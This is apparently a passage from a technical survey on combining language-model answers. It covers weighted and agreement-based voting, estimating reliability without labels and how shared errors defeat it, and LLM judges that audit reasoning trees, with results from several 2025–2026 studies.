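3. Give each problem a yes-or-no variable that records whether the weights satisfy its inequalities.
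4. Find the weights that satisfy the inequalities for as many problems as possible.

This is a mixed-integer program, meaning it has both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Standard software can solve it for about ten models and a thousand problems. When many sets of weights are equally good, the researchers choose one far from the boundaries, so a vote of limited size is less likely to go wrong.

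The method produced the AIME 2025 gain described earlier, from 90.0% for the best model to 93.3% for a mixture, but the weights were fitted to the same 30 problems used to measure accuracy. A fairer test fitted the weights to the 2024 competition for each of the 165 possible groups of three models. On the 2025 problems, the weighted vote matched or beat the group's best member in 106 groups and did worse in the other 59. The 106 include ties, which are easy to achieve because the program can put nearly all the weight on one model.

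### Choosing members that add information

Turkmen and colleagues choose which members to ask. They prove that, on two-option questions, the most accurate members form the best group of a given size if their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time. When members share errors, a slightly less accurate member can be more useful than a more accurate one if it provides information the others do not.

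They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the members' answers reduces uncertainty about the right one. A yes-or-no question with no clues has one bit of uncertainty. A member with 0.9 accuracy removes about 0.53 bits. After that, an exact copy of it removes no more, while an independent member with 0.6 accuracy removes about 0.01 bits. The algorithm starts with the most informative member, then repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty.

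The system then looks up the pattern of votes in the labelled data and returns the verdict that was most often right for that pattern. This can overrule a majority if, for example, certain models tend to be wrong when they agree against certain others. The method needs a lot of data, since twelve members can produce 4,096 patterns on a yes-or-no question. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their questions to estimate these quantities and tested on the rest.

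On medical questions, the lowest error rate was 16.3%, from five selected members. Picking the most accurate models instead gave 17.0%. The selected models came from four developers, whereas the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. On MMLU, six selected members had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

The gain over a single model was also small. In one run on each dataset, the most accurate model alone had an error rate of 16.9% on the medical questions and 15.0% on MMLU. Using all 13 models on MMLU raised the error rate to about 17.1%, because many vote patterns were too rare in the labelled data for reliable verdicts.

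A common selection rule that rewards accuracy but penalises similar answers was less successful. It soon added Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which were only about 66% accurate on the medical questions. The selected group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%, higher than that of the best model alone.

### Giving related models less weight

Bugaud reduces the weight of models that belong to a large family. Each model starts with its log-odds weight $w$, which the method changes to

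$$w\cdot\frac{q}{n^{0.4}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models in its family and $q$ is the accuracy of the family's best model. For the five Qwen2.5-VL models, $5^{0.4}$ is about 1.9. Before the adjustment for quality, the family therefore has the influence of about 2.6 votes, a compromise between five separate votes and one.

On three tests of questions about images, this beat log-odds voting by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The gains were statistically significant but small, and Bugaud calculated the models' accuracies from the same questions used to evaluate the vote. Giving each family one vote was worse on a test that requires reading text in images. Bugaud attributes this to two weak models, InternVL3 and Phi-4, which scored below 50% on that test and gained too much influence when every family counted equally.

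A model's family may also be a poor guide to its mistakes. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they shared a pre-training lineage and 43.9% if they did not. Bugaud measured a different form of dependence, whether models were wrong on the same questions, and three of the Qwen models in Bugaud's pool were variants of one model. The related models in the *Jury* pool differed greatly in size, purpose and accuracy. It is therefore safer to measure how much models' mistakes overlap on labelled questions than to infer it from the models' names.

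### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Labelled questions are expensive, but unlabelled ones are not, and under some assumptions the members' agreement on unlabelled questions reveals their accuracy. Two independent members with competences $p$ and $q$ agree on a two-option question with probability $a=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which rearranges to

$$2a-1=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Suppose a developer observes that the first of three members agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and that the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Putting these rates into the formula gives three equations in three unknowns. The developer can solve them to get competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 without knowing the correct answer to any question.

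However, competences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so on two-option questions the developer has to assume that the members are usually right. With three or more options, the developer has more evidence, because right answers coincide while independent wrong answers are spread across the other options.

Ai and colleagues offer three methods based on agreement:

- *OW-L* finds the accuracies that best fit the table of how often each pair of members gives each combination of answers. It then applies the log-odds weights, which the paper calls *Optimal Weight*.
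- *Inverse Surprising Popularity* (ISP) predicts each member's vote from the others' answers, using how their answers coincided across the dataset. It makes the prediction as if each of the others had given a different answer from its real one. The winner is the answer whose actual votes exceed the predicted votes by the most.
- *OW-I* treats the answers chosen by ISP as correct, counts how often each member matches them, and uses those rates as accuracies in the log-odds weights.

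With two options, ISP amounts to a weighted vote that favours members that usually agree with the others. A member's weight is 1 plus its average rate of agreement minus its average rate of disagreement. A member that agrees with the others 80% of the time has a weight of 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, two members are always right and two guess at random. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, while ISP is always right because it gives the two reliable members slightly more weight.

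But these weights vary too little to let a strong member outvote two weaker ones. Independent members that do better than guessing have ISP weights between 1 and 2. For members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 1.16, 1.10 and 1.10, so ISP always returns the majority answer. Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average advantage is at least as large under ISP as under majority voting, but a larger advantage does not always change the winner.

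They tested the methods on three tasks: choosing the better of two responses, answering MMLU questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers. Each task was run with 16 combinations of four models, one from each of four families. OW-L beat the majority vote in 47 of the 48 comparisons, and OW-I and ISP did so in 46. With the strongest model from each family, OW-L and OW-I gained 0.5 to 1.5 points.

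Adding the four weaker models to the four stronger ones lowered the accuracy of all three methods on every task. On MMLU, OW-I's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.6%. With ideal weights and independent errors, adding members could never make the vote less accurate, because a useless member would get a weight of 0.

Ai and colleagues also examined the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, all of them ties broken in favor of the right answer. ISP was right on 18.7% and the log-odds methods on 24.8%. Weighting therefore corrected some shared mistakes, but even the log-odds methods were wrong on about three-quarters of these questions.

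### How to judge a jury from its own testimony

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates reliability with a method called expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing the right answers and guessing who is reliable:

1. Assume at first that every member has a reliability of 0.6.
2. For each question, use these reliabilities to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right.
3. Set each member's new reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
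4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The system then keeps the reliabilities fixed and uses their log-odds to weight votes on new questions. The approach comes from a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for estimating the error rates of human observers.

It relies on strong assumptions. The right answer must be among those the members proposed. Each member must be equally reliable on every question and equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Most importantly, once the right answer is fixed, whether one member gives it must have no bearing on what the others say. Under a version of these assumptions with a fixed list of at least three options, the paper proves that the pattern of agreement determines every member's reliability. The proof requires at least three members to do better or worse than random guessing, and it holds even if all the members do worse.

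The experiment used nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. The 1,560 questions were mostly multiple choice. For each of ten random splits, the method learned from unlabelled answers to half of the questions and voted on the other half. The table shows average accuracy in percent. In the last row, each member's vote is divided among the answers it gave in eight samples, so a model that gives two different answers can contribute to the vote for both.

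| Votes from each member | Equal weights | Weights from agreement | Weights from right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| Shares of eight answers | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

Weights learned from agreement were about as good as weights learned from labelled questions. Most of the improvement came from questions where the right answer was present but had no clear lead. On these, accuracy rose from 6.2% with the majority vote to 55.5% with the weighted vote. The weighted vote was still right on 95.7% of the questions where the right answer did lead.

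Only the vote that used shares beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%. When each member gave one answer, the vote did not beat that model even with weights based on labelled questions. The probabilities calculated for the winning answers were also far too high, averaging 99.1% when those answers were right 76.9% of the time. A developer would need to correct these probabilities before using them to decide when to abstain.

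The paper also ran the methods of Ai and colleagues on its multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 62.3%, ISP 68.9%, OW-L 71.3% and OW-I 71.6%. These gains over the majority vote support the claim that agreement contains useful information. OW-L and OW-I ranked the members almost perfectly but overestimated every member's accuracy, by an average of 14 and 10 points respectively. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because the methods count agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of skill.

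### When most members share an error

Shared mistakes can distort these estimates much more if the members that make them are in the majority. Suppose five members answer questions with two options. Three always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while the other two are right 90% of the time and err independently. Each strong member agrees with the group of three on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of questions.

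Expectation maximisation first rates the three members' shared answer as more likely, because they always form a majority. It then raises its estimate of their reliability, which makes their answer seem even more likely. The estimates settle at nearly 100% for each of the three and 58% for each strong member. The weighted vote follows the three and is right 60% of the time, no better than a majority vote. With weights based on the members' true accuracies, it would be right 91.8% of the time.

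More unlabelled questions would not show which group to believe, because the votes would be exactly the same if the three were always right and the other two often made the same mistakes as each other. The votes could show only that the members are not independent. A few dozen labelled questions would be enough to show which group is right.

The nine models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* shared errors, but the experiments did not fail in this way. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The paper tried to allow for this by adding to each question a hidden tempting answer that might draw several members. With the eight-sample shares, this lowered accuracy by about half a point.

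A different failure did occur. With one answer from each of the nine members, the data always fitted slightly better under the assumption that the strongest models were nearly always wrong. A vote based on that assumption was right only about 9% of the time. The method avoided this result when it started with reliabilities of 0.6, but reached it on every split when it started at 0.3. The good results therefore depend partly on initially assuming that members are usually right.

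In groups of three, the method failed even from the normal start when each member's eight samples counted as one piece of evidence. Accuracy fell to an average of 15.8% in 58 of the 84 possible groups. Counting the samples separately prevented this in every group. A developer can detect most such failures without labels by checking how often the weighted vote matches the most common answer. On one split, the failed votes matched the most common answer on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others.

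### Why a popularity signal can change direction

The gains Ai and colleagues report seem to conflict with Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' finding that the surprisingly popular rule was usually right on BoolQ but usually wrong on HLE. Rules of this kind compare the votes an answer gets with the votes one would expect it to get. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that if 80% of people would choose an answer when it is right, 60% support does not show that it is right.

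With two options and predictions based on past agreement, the surprisingly popular rule gives each member a weight of 1 *minus* its excess agreement with the others, whereas ISP gives it 1 *plus* that amount. ISP therefore changes which members count most, from those that often dissent to those that usually agree, rather than simply reversing the surprisingly popular rule's choice.

Which is better depends on why the members agree. If they are mostly right, those that agree most with the others tend to be the most accurate, and ISP helps. If most of them share a misconception, ISP gives more weight to the members that hold it. Ai and colleagues' theory excludes shared misconceptions by assuming that every member does at least as well as guessing. An extension allows questions to differ in difficulty, but it still assumes that members do no worse than guessing on the hardest ones, so it doesn't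 cover questions that lead members to a particular wrong answer.

This assumption holds in only one of the two experiments. The strongest models in Ai and colleagues' tests were about 70% to 90% accurate, while every model in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study scored below 30% on the HLE questions, where guessing would score 50%. Other differences could matter. Ai and colleagues took one answer from each model and calculated the predictions from large datasets. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took many samples from each model, asked the models for predictions, and had only 35 HLE questions.

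The most likely explanation is whether the models do better or worse than guessing, because that can reverse the direction of the signal. This also fits ISP's gain of only 1.4 points on the MMLU questions with shared mistakes. To know which way to read the signal, a developer would need some questions of the relevant kind with known answers.

### Weighting compared with using the best member

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best member, a majority vote and a weighted vote. The first five weighted votes were computed without the correct answers, and the last three used Bugaud's adjustment for families.

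| Test and members | Best member | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better response, four models | 73.1 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| MMLU, four models | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Health-programme dropout, four models | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Mixed questions, nine small models, one answer each | 75.0 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| Mixed questions, nine small models, eight answers each | 75.3 | 63.1 | 76.9 |
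| Everyday photographs (VQAv2), 17 models | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Text in images (TextVQA), 17 models | 82.9 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Objects and their relations (GQA), 17 models | 64.3 | 63.7 | 64.3 |

Weighting beat the majority vote every time, but it beat the best member by more than one point only twice. On text in images, the majority vote was already 2.8 points ahead of the best member, and weighting added 0.4. Weighting turned a large loss into a clear gain only for the nine small models with eight answers each.

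Most of that gain came from the grade-school mathematics problems, where the weighted vote scored 20 points higher than the model that was best overall. On the two largest question sets, the difference was at most 0.2 points. Sending the mathematics problems to OLMo-2-1B and everything else to the best overall model would have scored 76.3%, compared with 76.9% for the weighted vote, and would have used one model per question instead of nine.

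Ai and colleagues argue that the best member is an unfair baseline for a method without labels, because finding it requires knowing the right answers. That is reasonable if a developer has no labelled questions and no other information about the models. But the agreement-based estimates ranked the nine small models almost perfectly, so the developer could also use those estimates to pick a single model.

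Larger gains are possible if the system judges each answer separately instead of giving each member a fixed weight. Bugaud trained a classifier to rate up to five candidate answers to each question. Like the selector of Si and colleagues, it took into account which members supported an answer, how accurate they were, and how many families they came from. On GQA it scored 66.5%, 2.2 points above the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 83.4% of the questions, so the classifier still missed many right answers.

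## Can a judge that reads the reasoning rescue an outvoted correct answer?

Weighting changes how much each vote counts, but it does not use the reasoning members write before they answer. That reasoning can reveal mistakes that the answers alone do not. A system can instead have another language model, a *judge*, read the reasoning and choose an answer.

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example. Kate is buying pizza for six friends, who will each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. Three members work out how many pizzas Kate needs:

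- One calculates that the friends will eat 36 cheese slices and 24 pepperoni slices. That makes three pizzas of each kind, or six in total, which is correct.
- One adds six and four to get ten slices per friend, and so loses track of which slices come from which size of pizza.
- One counts Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem mentions only what the friends eat.

The vote returned a wrong total. Both mistakes are easy to see in the reasoning, but a count of final answers does not show them.

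### How AgentAuditor works

Yang and colleagues built a system called AgentAuditor, which finds the points where the members' reasoning diverges and has a judge compare the next few steps:

1. A program splits each member's reasoning into short steps, each containing roughly one fact, calculation or inference.
2. The program merges the steps into a tree. It represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers and compares it with the steps already at that point in the tree. If the closest one is similar enough, the two steps share a place; otherwise the new step starts a branch.
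3. Wherever the tree branches, the program gives the judge the question, the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The judge picks a branch. Its instructions are to check the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the conditions in the question and any unstated assumptions, and to prefer concise reasoning.
5. The system follows that branch to the next split and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case the judge makes an early mistake, then have the judge choose among their answers at the end.

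In the pizza example, the tree first splits where one member adds the two kinds of slices together, and again where another multiplies by seven.

The judge reads a repeated argument only once because matching steps are merged, but it still sees how many members support each branch. It may favour the larger group despite instructions to ignore popularity.

Yang and colleagues therefore train the judge on questions with known answers. They find splits where one branch leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one, then adjust the judge so it is more likely to choose the right branch. They balance the examples so the size of a group does not reveal which branch is right, and they vary the order of the branches.

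### What the judge gains and loses

With small members (3 to 8 billion parameters), AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organising the members' discussion.

A judge can rescue a correct minority, but it can also overturn a correct majority. The table shows the percentage of right answers each method gave in these two situations. The ordinary judge reads the members' full solutions without a tree. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems.

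| | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary judge | 89.60 | 6.70 | 83.33 | 72.73 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28 | 65.35 | 91.67 | 81.82 |

The AMC percentages are consistent with 12 cases where the majority was correct and 11 where a minority was. AgentAuditor therefore probably rescued nine of those 11 minority answers and the ordinary judge eight, a difference too small to mean much.

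Whether a judge improves on the vote depends on how often each situation arises. Let $M$ be the share of questions on which the majority is right, and $R$ the share on which only a minority is right. If the judge loses a fraction $l$ of the correct majorities and recovers a fraction $g$ of the correct minorities, it changes accuracy by $gR-lM$. It therefore helps only if

$$\frac{R}{M}>\frac{l}{g}.$$

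On GSM8K, the ordinary judge loses 10.40% of correct majorities and recovers 6.70% of correct minorities, so it would help only if correct minorities outnumbered correct majorities by more than 1.5 to 1. AgentAuditor loses 2.72% and recovers 65.35%, so it would help at any ratio above about 0.04 to 1.

The actual ratio is usually somewhere between these. When twelve models voted on medical questions, the vote was right on 88.0% and outvoted a right answer on 8.5%, a ratio of about 0.1 to 1. At the GSM8K rates, AgentAuditor would raise the accuracy by about 3 points and the ordinary judge would lower it by almost 9, although nobody has shown that the rates carry over to medicine.

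The ordinary judge's rates may also be misleading. A judge that lost 10.4% of correct majorities and recovered so few correct minorities would score at least 7 points below the vote on GSM8K, but the ordinary judge's overall results ranged from 2.3 points below the vote to 1.8 points above it. The true break-even ratio for ordinary judges is therefore probably much lower than 1.5 to 1.

### How much the tree and the training help

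Yang and colleagues also tested each part of the method on two sets of factual questions. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, while TriviaQA covers general knowledge. Every method chose among the same three answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.79 | 59.87 |
| Ordinary judge | 30.45 | 58.53 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained judge | 32.31 | 60.93 |
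| AgentAuditor, trained judge | 34.17 | 63.37 |

The tree improved on the ordinary judge by about 2 points, and training added about 2 more. The researchers did not train an ordinary judge in the same way, so training might give it some of the same benefit without the tree.

On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge recovered 53.0% of the outvoted right answers, and the trained judge recovered 47.7%. The ordinary judge still scored lower because it overruled the vote on 45.7% of the questions where members disagreed, compared with 25.6% for the trained judge, and so lost more right answers.

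A judge of this kind cannot help when every member is wrong. All members were wrong in 83.1% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA, so fixing most of the remaining errors would require better members.

The benefit was also smaller when the members were stronger. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor beat voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points when the members were Llama models with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points when they were Qwen models with 7 billion, whose vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

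### Judges that share the members' mistakes

A judge may find a wrong argument convincing for the same reason the members did. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 686 of these, and the lone member was right on 175. GPT-4o then read the debates and decided whether to overturn the majority. It rescued 70 right answers but wrongly overturned the majority 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

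This count may overstate the harm GPT-4o did, because it is based on the majority being right in all of the other 511 splits. That would make these disputed majorities as accurate as the answers to the remaining questions, where the members mostly agreed. More likely, both sides were wrong in some of the splits. If at least 24 of the 94 reversals only replaced one wrong answer with another, GPT-4o did no net harm.

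He and colleagues did better with a conventional classifier built from decision trees. It used 22 features of each debate, such as how often members endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position or offered new arguments. It made 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones, raising accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, but accuracy still rose by 1.4 points without them. The researchers chose a cut-off for each dataset using the same questions on which they reported accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

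Newer judges seem less likely to follow a majority merely because it is one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) asked judges to compare two answers, then added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. None of five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met the paper's threshold for bias, but five of eight *typed decision models*, which return probabilities without writing an explanation, did. For two of these, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, the claim changed 26 and 27 of every 100 verdicts, beyond what chance would explain, compared with six for Qwen itself.

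However, a judge can dismiss a bare claim that an answer is popular more easily than a plausible argument that several members repeat. Lukassen and colleagues also found that an emotional tone or an invented citation could still turn the 2026 language models against the better answer. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with direct access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still marked the work as failed because of a false note from an "expert" claiming that something was wrong.

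Taking a majority vote among several judges brings back the original problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that such a panel gained little because the judges' errors were not independent.

### A larger test with newer models

The largest of these tests is in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, generated answers to 16,278 multiple-choice questions, then ranked sets of eight answers by reading the reasoning.

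The researchers combined this ranking with the vote by giving the answer in position $i$ a weight of $(9-i)^t$. When $t=0$, every answer counts equally, as in a majority vote. When $t=2$, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so two matching answers at the top outweigh six matching answers below them, 113 to 91. When $t=5$, the top answer always wins.

Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, the judge's first choice 69.0%, and the combination 70.8% to 71.0% for values of $t$ from 2 to 4. The judge's first choice did better than the vote on questions where up to five-eighths of the model's answers were right. It did 3.2 points worse than the vote where more than five-eighths, but not all, were right.

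The judge was least reliable on the questions with the fewest right answers, where it ranked a right answer above a wrong one less than half the time. It still improved on voting there, because a vote almost never succeeds on such questions.

These gains may be larger than they would be in a normal system. To vary the answers, each prompt asked the model to consider a particular option, which changed from one sample to the next. This probably scattered the votes. A single answer was right only 42.5% of the time, although about three-quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, on which the weakest of Donghwan Kim's 30 models scored 49%.

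In a separate test, Ji and colleagues had five copies of the model answer 2,450 medical questions, and the gain was much smaller. A vote scored 41.1%, while discussion followed by a judge scored 42.2% and used more than twice as much text. When the most common initial answer was wrong and another member was right, the system with the judge still returned that wrong answer 73% of the time.

### Does the judge actually use the reasoning?

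A judge may choose well because it can answer the question without the reasoning. Ji and colleagues tested this by varying what the judge could see in 713 sets of answers in which the right ones were outnumbered. The table shows how often the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one; guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge saw | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Answers with their reasoning | 68.4% |
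| Answers only | 65.4% |
| Reasoning only | 65.5% |
| Answers with reasoning taken from other answers | 48.2% |

The judge did use the reasoning, since mismatched reasoning ruined its ranking. But matching reasoning added only 3 points over the answers alone, so on these questions the judge acted largely as another voter.

AgentAuditor's results on GSM8K are more encouraging. It recovered about twice as many correct minority answers as a model that solved each problem again and picked the matching answer, which recovered 34.65% of them. Finding the mistake in a written calculation may be easier than avoiding it in a new one, though AgentAuditor's judge also had the benefit of training.

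A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. A model can guess and then write a plausible justification, or reach the right answer and explain it badly. This matters less in mathematics, because a valid derivation proves the answer however the model found it. It is a bigger problem when an argument rests on facts the judge cannot check, because a fluent explanation for a guess may look as good as one based on knowledge.

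### A judge that writes its own answer

A judge that can write a new answer can give one that no member proposed. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem, correct or combine them, and write a final solution. The original version of the same model generated the eight solutions.

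On AIME 2025, majority voting scored 45.9%, the untrained judge 44.9% and the trained judge 50.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was right 61.4% of the time, so the trained judge achieved only about a quarter of the improvement over voting that would come from always picking a correct solution when there was one. On one problem, all eight solutions were wrong, but the judge found the correct answer after its reasoning went back and forth between that answer and one of the wrong ones.

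The judge did best when trained on examples where the majority was wrong, plus a moderate number where it was right. When trained only on examples with wrong majorities, it scored 46.1% on AIME 2025, because it seldom succeeded and so had little to learn from. When the researchers kept all the examples with correct majorities, which far outnumbered the others, it scored 46.7%.

The trained judge also improved on voting when the stronger Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions. It gained about 1 point on two years of AIME problems, and 8.4 and 4.3 points on two years of a harder competition, HMMT. A judge can therefore still improve noticeably on voting when the members are stronger, if the questions are hard enough.

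### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

A program can test some answers directly, by running code against examples with known results, substituting a solution back into an equation, or confirming that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on training small models to choose among candidate solutions, points out that choosing well is much less of a problem where such checks exist.

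The number of members behind an answer then makes no difference. Suppose four of five members write the same faulty program and one writes a correct one. A vote would choose the faulty program every time. If tests accept the correct program and have a 90% chance of catching the fault, they reject either all four faulty copies or none, and the correct program wins 90% of the time. With a perfect check, the system would be right whenever at least one member was, so its accuracy would equal the oracle accuracy.

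Real checks are less complete. Tests can miss a fault, especially if the model that wrote them misinterpreted the task in the same way as the members did. A proof checker can confirm a proof of a statement that differs from the one the user meant. Many questions, such as those about law or medicine, have no automatic check.

Even in mathematics, checking the calculation may not catch a misreading of the question. In the pizza problem, a calculator would confirm that seven people eating six slices each need 42. To reject that step, the judge had to notice that Kate was not one of the people eating.
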